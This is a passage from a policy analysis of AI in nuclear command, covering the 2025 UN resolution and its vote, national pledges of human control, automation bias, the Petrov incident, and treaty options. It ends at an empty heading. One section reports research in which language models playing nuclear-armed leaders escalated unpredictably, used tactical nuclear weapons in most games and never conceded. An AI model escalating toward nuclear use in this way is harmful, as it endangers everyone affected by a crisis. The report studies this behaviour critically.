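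The text is less clear about early warning because it refers only to "command, control and communications systems". American officials would count warning satellites and radars among these. But Chinese officials use the term more narrowly and could read the demand as excluding those sensors, where an error might start.

The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that affirm human control and put it into practice. These policies should state that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The word "initiate" is ambiguous, because a program that reports incoming missiles starts the process in which a president decides whether to retaliate. If that counts as initiating a decision, the rule would forbid much automated warning, and if it does not, software could do everything up to the final order. The drafters could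 have avoided this ambiguity by listing the tasks that need a person, but they would have had to agree on which tasks to include.

"Nuclear-weapon states" usually means the five recognised by the NPT. On that reading, the request to publish policies does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, although the general demand for human control does. The preamble cites statements on human control by all of the five except Russia. States that publish a policy may also inform "relevant forums" about it, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". No one would check whether a state's practice matched its policy, and Mennesson and Harjani list accountability among the questions governments have yet to answer.

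Finally, the Assembly asked treaty meetings and other forums to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026. The First Committee met again that October, but it is unclear whether the sponsors brought a new text to a vote.

### The vote

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. These states had voted the same way in October 2016, when the First Committee voted to start negotiations on the nuclear ban, except that North Korea had voted in favour.

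The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The Central African Republic has signed the nuclear ban treaty, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* does not list it among the eight opponents in the committee. Its government has relied on Russian forces for security, which may explain why it opposed the resolution.

No umbrella state voted against the resolution. Australia voted for it, and most of the others probably abstained, since it is hard to see who else would account for the 44 abstentions. The Assembly voted on three related texts the same day, and their vote totals, reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, help explain the result.

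| Subject of the resolution, 1 December 2025 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| The nuclear ban treaty | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Governments treated AI in nuclear command as a nuclear issue rather than a military AI issue. The resolution on it had almost exactly as many supporters as the one on the nuclear ban treaty, and about 50 fewer than each of the two on military AI. The supporters were not all the same states, since Australia, for example, supported the nuclear command resolution but abstained on the treaty resolution. But the sponsors clearly did not win over many governments that reject the treaty.

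They did reduce the opposition, from 45 votes to nine. An umbrella state that votes for the nuclear ban contradicts its own defence policy, but it can demand human control without giving up its ally's protection. Most umbrella states still did not vote for this demand, probably because their three nuclear-armed allies opposed it. By abstaining, they avoided quarrelling with those allies or voting against human control.

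Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) also records votes on individual paragraphs, which any delegation can request. There were eleven such votes on the autonomous weapons text but only two on the nuclear command text. The Assembly kept the paragraph about AI's technical failings by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, and the paragraph that put the subject on the next agenda by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. There was no separate vote on the demand for human control, so opponents never had to say whether they objected to the principle itself.

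### The reasons governments gave

Russia gave the fullest explanation. It argued that governments should not separate AI from the wider balance between nuclear forces, and that the discussion should be mainly among states with nuclear weapons. It also called the initiative premature because governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations.

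The complaint about definitions is partly right. The demand for human control covers every kind of nuclear command system, so it does not need a definition of AI. But it does need a definition of human control, which the resolution does not give. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's assessment has the authority to reject it but hardly any time to judge whether it is right. The usual remedy is to negotiate a definition, and the Assembly's request for "common understandings" would have allowed that. Russia voted against the whole text, including this request.

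Russia's claim that nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion also has some force, because only they know how their systems work and only they can change them. Australia similarly called these states integral to any future discussions. However, countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a nuclear war, as the nuclear ban's supporters had argued, and the nuclear-armed states were not negotiating rules on AI in nuclear command among themselves, although the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on a single sentence about it.

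The United States, Britain and France said they could not support a text that ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to Mennesson and Harjani. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as using AI to help verify that a state has dismantled its weapons. It does not address whether better software might prevent a false alarm. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, lists fewer false alarms among the reasons states want AI in these systems. The three governments were therefore right that the text is one-sided.

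This doesn't explain why they voted no, because other states with much the same complaint voted differently. China gave a similar reason and abstained. Australia also wanted more balance and more about the opportunities, but it voted in favour because it thought the text sent "an important demand signal" about human control.

The United States may have opposed the resolution out of a broader dislike of international rules on AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's objection to a separate resolution on military AI in general, which it said risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The same objection would apply to the resolution on nuclear command.

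Britain and France opposed the nuclear resolution but not the general one. The Assembly cited their statement that they keep people in control of nuclear decisions, yet they voted against a demand to do so. They most likely did not want the Assembly to set any rules for nuclear forces. ORF suggests that the major nuclear-armed states opposed the text to avoid future commitments that might constrain their strategy. Mennesson and Harjani similarly think that these states wanted to prevent a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. Neither explanation is proven, but both fit the separate vote on the agenda, in which eight states opposed even discussing the subject again.

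Pakistan's reasons for abstaining were more specific. It said that the resolution overlooked risks outside nuclear command, and that nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage these systems and how much they disclose. The first point is strong, because human control of India's nuclear command would not have made the Indian strike near Pakistan's command centres in May 2025 less dangerous. The second matters most to a state with a small arsenal, which may depend on keeping its enemy uncertain. A state could publish a policy on human control without revealing where its command posts are, but a detailed account of how people exercise that control might help an enemy disrupt it.

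India also abstained, though it seems to have few objections to the principle. ORF reports that India told the First Committee in October 2025 that human judgment and oversight are essential in military uses of AI, and sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same view in the resolution and in a statement India made to the Conference on Disarmament in 2026. India might therefore be more likely than Russia or the United States to vote for a later text.

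### The two treaty conferences of 2026

The Assembly's request to treaty meetings was first tested at the 2026 NPT Review Conference. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, despite the growing debate about it. The parties did not agree on an outcome document, so they could not adopt a passage on AI.

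Any of the five nuclear-weapon states could have blocked such a passage even at a more successful conference. Months earlier, four of them had voted against the resolution and China had abstained. Russia considered any commitment premature, while the three Western states wanted AI's benefits included. All five might have accepted a sentence promising that people will decide on the use of nuclear weapons, since every one except Russia had already said something similar. But that promise would not have covered AI used for warning or advice.

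The parties to the nuclear ban treaty adopted a passage on AI at their Review Conference on 4 December 2026. They warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could raise the risks of nuclear weapons, as WGAU reported, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The passage covers early warning, which the Assembly's wording had left out a year earlier.

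The members could agree on this passage because the nuclear-armed states had stayed away, but that also means no government that runs a nuclear command system has agreed to it. The passage is a request to those nine governments, six of which had voted against a similar request in the General Assembly. Its reported wording addresses only them, although the members have far more influence over companies on their own territory that might supply AI to a nuclear force, such as the imagined company in Dublin.

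### Does a rule on control make the weapons acceptable?

Some disarmament advocates have reason to be uneasy about the resolution. By demanding that people control nuclear weapons, governments may imply that nuclear weapons under human control are acceptable, yet people were in full control of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A government that promises to keep AI out of the launch decision can also present itself as a responsible nuclear power even while it builds more warheads.

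For much the same reason, campaigners for the nuclear ban had rejected a treaty that would prohibit only the use of nuclear weapons, and non-nuclear governments remain alert to the danger. In the debate of October 2025, South Africa warned against arms control agreements that aim at "restrictions and restraint rather than reduction". Egypt said it could not support language that diluted the duty of nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. Both were objecting to a Japanese resolution on steps towards disarmament, not the AI resolution, but their reasoning applies to any rule that makes nuclear weapons safer without reducing their number.

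Mexico answered the objection when it introduced the draft. It said that governments must understand the measures in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament, because only the elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee safety from them. The resolution repeats this point, using the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times, including in all three paragraphs that ask governments to act. The preamble adds that measures to reduce nuclear risks "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament".

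Legally, this wording is enough to prevent anyone from fairly citing the resolution as permission to keep nuclear weapons. It is weaker politically, because "pending" sets no date for elimination. The NPT's duty to negotiate on disarmament has no deadline either, and Tony Blair could still read that treaty as giving Britain a right to nuclear weapons. A government can likewise quote the resolution's demand for human control and leave out the words about elimination.

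Analysts at ORF draw that conclusion even though they note the statement that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. They write that the resolution acknowledged "serious impediments to the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which it did not, and praise it as a way past the "impasse in the disarmament debate". They see it as a practical alternative to a stalled debate, although its sponsors wanted a temporary measure on the way to abolition.

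The Assembly also cites a statement in which Britain and France promise human involvement in "informing and executing sovereign decisions", a phrase that treats the use of nuclear weapons as something a state is entitled to decide. The Assembly only "takes note" of the statement, which in UN language implies neither approval nor disapproval. Still, the sponsors included nuclear-armed states' description of their own rights in a text meant to support disarmament, when they could have cited the promise without those words.

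The vote is evidence against the objection that the resolution makes nuclear weapons more respectable. If it did, nuclear-armed states would have had a reason to support it, and none did. But they may have had a better option. They can make their own promises of human control, gaining whatever credit that brings while choosing the wording and leaving out any mention of elimination.

Limited rules need not prevent a ban if their supporters keep asking for one, as the sponsors of resolution 80/23 do. The CCW's 1996 rule on self-destructing mines could have persuaded the public that modern mines were harmless, but governments still agreed to a complete ban a year later. The comparison is imperfect because those governments could ban their own mines, while the sponsors have no nuclear weapons to give up.

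The sponsors could probably have won more votes by adding a sentence welcoming AI that makes nuclear command safer, as Australia and the three Western nuclear powers wanted. That sentence might well have been accurate, but nuclear-armed governments could have quoted it to argue that better software has made their arsenals safe enough to keep. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty did not face this choice in December 2026. Their declaration calls for human control and describes an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons as "imperative", and no nuclear-armed government was present for them to win over.

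## Pledges by nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control

No nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's demand for human control, but most have made their own promises. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by the other two, Israel and North Korea. The promises are worded differently, and a single verb can determine whether a promise covers the software in a warning centre.

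### What each government promised

In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, the United Kingdom left open the use of AI in its strategic systems but promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" regardless. A month later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) made a broader promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for the NPT review conference. They pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

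The word "informing" is important because it extends the promise to warnings and advice, which a promise about the decision alone would leave to software. However, the three governments did not list the critical actions, so each can decide for itself whether reading a satellite image is one of them. They also described the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", which means none of them expected to change anything.

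| Date | Who promised | What people must control | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Yes, if the government considers them critical |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| December 2024 | US Congress | The execution of the president's decisions | No |
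| November 2025 | China | "All relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
| May 2026 | United States | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
| May 2026 | Russia | People's judgment plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |

Pakistan has said that it supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse that principle. France repeated its 2022 promise in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference. Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 is the only one of these texts that a legislature passed. It is also among the narrowest, since it requires "positive human actions" only in carrying out the president's decisions.

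Russia's promise is hard to interpret. In December 2024, Russia objected to phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. Eighteen months later, in its own report to the NPT conference, it referred to a "decisive role" for people without defining that phrase either. The phrase leaves room for machines to play a smaller role, and Russia did not explain how large that role could be.

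American officials usually promise a human "in the loop". Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, the machine cannot engage a target until a person has selected it and authorised the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop what the machine has begun but does not have to approve it. These definitions were written for weapons, and a warning system has no target to authorise, so it is unclear what a human in the loop would have to do when the system is "informing" a president. An officer who reads every satellite image would count as in the loop, but one who only glances at a summary might count too.

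### The clause that came and went

The United States first tried to spread the 2022 promise to other countries. In February 2023 it published a draft declaration on military AI. One clause said that all states should keep human control of actions critical to nuclear decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official responsible for arms control, wanted even countries without nuclear weapons to adopt the principle. According to VOA, she argued that "the norm is important" and would grow stronger with each country that accepted it.

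When the declaration launched that November, it no longer included the clause. Su and colleagues report that consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". This explanation is a little odd, because the two allies with nuclear weapons had accepted the same wording a year earlier.

The declaration still has provisions that would be useful in a missile-warning centre. Steene, who helped develop it at the Pentagon, and Jenks explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. States that endorse it should test such software throughout its life, be able to switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways, and train users not to trust it too much. A government that did this for its missile-warning software would reduce the risk more than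 one that only promised to let its president decide. But the declaration is voluntary, and a government can endorse it without saying whether it applies these measures to nuclear command.

The nuclear clause appeared again in September 2024, at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries endorsed the clause, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not endorse it.

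The clause was left out again in February 2026, when the next summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña, produced a text that does not mention nuclear weapons. REAIM (2026) states only that AI decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, including Britain, France and Pakistan but not the United States or China. An expert commission attached to the summits had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to set conditions on their arsenals. These governments have been more willing to repeat the promise of human control in their own reports than in joint texts.

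### The American and Chinese presidents

China was slower to commit. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the White House disclosed before the Seoul summit that China had refused to promise human control of nuclear decisions. But on 16 November 2024, two months after declining to endorse the Seoul text, China agreed to a similar principle when President Xi Jinping met President Biden in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called this the first such statement by the two countries.

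The agreement is one sentence long and leaves out the word "informing", so it does not cover warnings or advice.

Presidents Trump and Xi have since discussed AI more generally. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

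A nuclear strike is clearly a major military operation, so Bessent's version would cover everything in the 2024 sentence and much more. The Chinese account does not confirm his version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention military operations. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

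### Stanislav Petrov and the meaning of control

A president could keep most of these promises and still approve a launch based on one program's warning of incoming missiles and another's recommendation to retaliate. That possibility is becoming less hypothetical. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command was still asking Congress for help in adopting AI. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Correll was describing the analysis of large streams of data, not launch decisions.

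To really be in control, a person needs the authority to refuse, enough time, some information from outside the machine, and some reason to doubt what the machine reports. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov caught in 1983 involved all four. Just after midnight on 26 September, the Soviet system reported one American missile and then four more, and Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

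Petrov had no authority to launch. His job was to report his judgment to his superiors, who would have had little other information. He also had to be willing to contradict the warning system, and he later said that his colleagues were soldiers trained to follow orders. His superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his log, which was unlikely to encourage other officers to take the same risk.

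He had some independent information from Soviet ground radars, which worked separately from the satellites and showed nothing. AI could remove this kind of check without anyone intending it. A program that combines satellite and radar data into one picture gives the officer one answer instead of two. Kimball quotes a warning by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, that such a picture "may create false confidence". Two warning programs trained on the same data may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is only weak evidence that an attack is real.

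Petrov doubted the alarm because he knew the warning system was new and unreliable, and because starting a war with only five missiles made no sense. He still thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. An officer who works with a modern AI model may find it harder to see why it reached its conclusion. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on technology policy, who worries that this opacity will make people doubt AI systems in an emergency. That would also be dangerous, because an officer who distrusts every alarm would dismiss a real one.

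Under the promises about "the decision", the Soviet Union could have replaced Petrov with a program and still said truthfully that people decided on nuclear use. The broader American, British and French promise might rule out such a replacement, if those governments count an officer's judgment of a warning as a critical action.

### How readily people trust a machine

Petrov is famous for resisting the system, but automation bias is easier to see when operators follow it. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They had the authority to hold fire, but little time and no good independent information.

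Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias on a larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change it. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

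The result supports the American declaration's recommendation of training, but also suggests that a short course could be worse than none. The participants were members of the public who faced no danger and had no commander waiting for an answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how trust varies with knowledge than of how often a warning officer would accept a false alarm.

Better software does not remove the problem, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is 0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001), or about 9 per cent. If new software makes false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm is still false about half the time. But staff would see a false alarm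 about once in 270 years instead of once in 27, so hardly anyone would have seen the system fail. A crisis would raise the chance of a real attack, but when any event is very rare, false alarms can still make up a large share of all alarms.

### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied what AI models do when they make the decisions themselves. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight AI agents run imaginary countries for 14 turns. They tried five language models and three starting situations, one of them peaceful. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that companies give chatbots before release, so the results partly reflect a model that governments would be unlikely to buy.

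That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts took broadly similar approaches but differed in many individual choices. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

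For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn they chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in to its opponent, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when a deadline approached.

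The models' behaviour near a deadline deserves attention because a nuclear warning always comes with a deadline. The other results call for more caution. The sample was small, at 21 games, and listing nuclear weapons as numbered options may encourage a player to use them. The models had nothing to lose and may have treated the crisis as fiction. All three have newer successors, which could behave better or worse.

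None of these experiments tested the use that governments are considering, in which AI advises a person who makes the decision. Researchers could test this by giving some teams of officers an AI adviser and others none, then sending each team a false alarm to see how many catch it. They should also include some genuine warnings, because a team that dismisses every warning would otherwise get a perfect score.

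### The case for AI in nuclear command

Supporters can draw the opposite lesson from 1983, because the Soviet software failed before Petrov had to act. A modern program trained on thousands of images of sunlit clouds might never have raised the alarm. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The choice is therefore between older and newer software, with people involved in either case.

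The shortage of training data matters less for detection than for judgment. Countries launch hundreds of rockets into space each year and test missiles regularly. A model can learn from these what a launch looks like, but not whether an unexpected launch means war. There is therefore a good case for using AI to detect missiles and a much weaker one for letting it assess an enemy's intentions.

Faster detection could also give a leader more time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. After detection, checks and briefings, a president may have less than ten minutes left to decide, so saving two minutes would increase the decision time by more than a fifth. In their 2022 paper, the three Western governments promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action", and good warning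 software could help them keep that promise.

AI could also check whether a warning is false, as Petrov did. A separate program, built by different people and trained on different data, could search every alarm for signs of a fault. If it could only lower confidence in a warning and never raise it, its mistakes would delay retaliation but could not cause it. A country with missile submarines at sea could accept that delay because an enemy could not destroy all its weapons at once, but a country with a few vulnerable missiles might not.

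### Why let the possessors set the rule

The main advantage of these pledges is that they involve the governments that have nuclear weapons. They also suit those governments' interests, because no leader wants to lose the power to decide on nuclear war or to have a rival's computer start one by mistake. The pledges don't require anyone to give up a warhead. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may have better prospects than agreements on other nuclear or AI questions. It considers a return to the old superpower treaties unlikely.

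The promise has also survived a change of administration in the United States. The Trump administration dropped its predecessor's policy on landmines and changed sides on autonomous weapons at the UN, but in May 2026 it repeated the promise of a human in the loop "in all cases". Russia and India made their clearest statements that same year. Voluntary rules can also become more detailed over time. The Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* proposes a non-binding code for all of nuclear command because a treaty seems remote, and cites an existing voluntary code on missile proliferation as a precedent.

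Governments have mostly promised what they would do today anyway, but they may be tempted to automate in the future. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to act, and analysts believe that Russia has kept the system. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might one day want to remove the crew, and a public pledge would make that choice somewhat harder to defend.

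The more serious weakness is that none of the statements quoted in the Arms Control Association's factsheet names a use of AI that a government has given up. The factsheet found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice. A government can change its policy on its own, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had. The United States has been adding AI to the stages before the decision to use nuclear weapons, where the narrower promises do not apply.

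Kimball proposes rules that would cover those stages. He would keep warning software physically disconnected from the systems that can launch weapons, and he would not let AI choose targets, either in advance or during a war. Nuclear-armed states would also report regularly to a group of government experts on how they use AI. Disconnecting the warning software should be easy to accept, since no government admits to wanting a direct link. The rule on targets would be harder to accept, because it would restrict AI in the planning work where military commanders find it attractive. It would also have to define what counts as AI choosing a target, since planners have used computers to match weapons to targets for decades.

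Some of the most useful measures would give leaders time to decide, without mentioning AI. Nobel laureates who met in Chicago in 2025 called for preserving decision time as well as human control, according to European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Kimball similarly wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. A president who intends to wait until the first warheads explode does not have to decide within ten minutes whether to trust a warning from a satellite, an officer or a program. The United States has kept the option of launching on warning the whole time it has promised to keep a human in control.

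## Whether one treaty could cover both

The promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons are voluntary, apart from one clause in an American statute. Several groups therefore called in 2026 for a treaty on AI in nuclear command, and had to decide whether to tie it to the abolition of nuclear weapons. Governments faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when they disagreed over whether to ban chemical and biological weapons together.

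### The split between chemical and biological weapons

Governments first put chemical and biological weapons into one treaty in 1925, more or less by chance. At a Geneva conference on regulating the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. According to a history of the talks by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, other delegations thought this would discriminate against countries that made no gas of their own. The United States then suggested banning the use of gas instead. Poland asked to add bacteriological warfare, and nobody objected. A League of Nations study had found a year earlier that biological weapons were not particularly formidable, so governments gave up little by including them.

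The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let states make and keep them. Many states also reserved the right to use them against countries outside the treaty, or against an enemy that used them first. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, considers that these reservations reduced the treaty to a promise of no first use. Italy broke the protocol in Ethiopia in 1935, and Japan began using chemical weapons in China two years later.

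After 1945, disarmament talks continued to treat chemical and biological weapons together and made no progress. In August 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and in July 1969 it submitted a draft treaty. The United States agreed with Britain, for reasons set out in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept them to deter others from using them. Those states would not disarm without reliable assurance that their rivals had disarmed too. Biological weapons raised fewer such problems, and the United States saw no reason to delay banning them. Lord Shepherd, a British minister, added that there was "perhaps a greater need" to deal with biological weapons because of what they could do (Hansard, 1969).

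The Soviet Union replied that governments had always treated chemical and biological weapons together, and that a separate biological ban might intensify the chemical arms race. Poland told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that the question was political and fundamental, not technical. Morocco proposed a compromise in which a single treaty would ban biological weapons at once and chemical weapons after a fixed period, during which the parties would negotiate how to verify the chemical ban.

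The two superpowers settled the matter in favor of banning biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and at the end of March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a ban on biological weapons alone. According to a letter that April from the United Nations Office at Geneva (1971) to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, the West refused to ban chemical weapons for now, and the Soviet side had decided that "a partial agreement was better than none at all". Mexico, Sweden and even Japan, an American ally, had supported a joint ban. According to the letter, they felt that support for their position had suddenly been withdrawn.

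The General Assembly endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention by 110 votes to none in December 1971. France abstained, partly because it feared the treaty might weaken the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons. China called the treaty a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons. Both countries joined in 1984. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Goldblat, 1997) reports that most members had joined on condition that the treaty counted as a step towards a ban on chemical weapons. Article IX therefore obliges every party to keep negotiating such a ban in good faith.

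Separating biological from chemical weapons produced the first treaty to abolish an entire category of weapon, but the chemical ban took another 21 years. In the meantime, Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. That already violated the Geneva Protocol, so another treaty probably would not have stopped it. The West would not sign a joint ban in 1971 anyway. The later chemical ban also included inspectors, which the biological ban still lacks.

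The lack of inspectors made violations hard to confirm. When anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States suspected a leak from a biological weapons facility. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit until 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. But the split did not cause this weakness. Fred Mulley, the minister who submitted the British draft, had told Parliament that no advance inspection could rule out illicit production of either weapon (Hansard, 1969).

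Goldblat attributes the quick agreement to ban biological weapons to their low military value. They were unpredictable and of limited use in combat, so negotiators thought a cheat would gain little and accepted a ban without inspections. Chemical weapons were useful, so no state would give them up without inspections. Machines with the authority to launch nuclear weapons resemble biological weapons in that no government admits to wanting them, while nuclear arsenals resemble chemical weapons, which states kept for deterrence. The precedent therefore favours banning automated launch first, with a promise to continue with disarmament.

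The comparison has limits, however. Unlike the ban on biological weapons, which did nothing to make poison gas safer, a rule on AI would make the remaining weapons safer. Some disarmament advocates fear that this would also make nuclear arsenals more respectable. A new promise to keep negotiating might also achieve little, given that nuclear arsenals still exist even though the NPT has included a promise to negotiate disarmament since 1968.

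### What the laureates' assembly asked for

The best-known call for a binding rule came from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, held from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome. Its initiators were an earlier assembly of laureates and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), the doctors' federation that started ICAN, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). More than 200 people attended. According to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), they included AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

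*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the Rome declaration adopted by participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, opposes letting any automated system make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. A separate section calls for negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed period, and for support for both the NPT and the nuclear ban treaty. The declaration therefore addresses both AI and nuclear weapons, but does not ask for a single treaty covering them.

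IPPNW wanted a stricter rule. On its website, it says it went to the assembly to argue for abolition through the nuclear ban treaty and for a "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons systems. It demands that all nine nuclear-armed states keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. The declaration does not mention a firewall. But Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, said at the time of the assembly that the integration of AI was already well under way and "cannot be reversed", so the weapons themselves must be abolished. If she is right, a firewall could protect only the systems that do not yet contain AI.

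Kimball, who also spoke there, wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control through coordinated action or a binding agreement. He considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them, as the United States did with landmines. Besides the limits on warning software and targeting described earlier, he proposes automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that no person had approved.

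Specialists who met in Rome the day before the assembly doubted that one treaty could do everything. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has worked on nuclear disarmament since the 1950s, summarised their discussion in *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The specialists noted that AI is a general-purpose technology and that private companies develop much of it, so governments will probably need several layers of rules. But they thought verification problems should not delay an early agreement that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

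Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network likewise argues that the two dangers "require different instruments". States can reduce and eventually eliminate their nuclear stockpiles, but AI is already part of intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. He thinks the proposed treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time, and that governments could set up hotlines for AI incidents in the meantime.

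### Defining what the rule forbids

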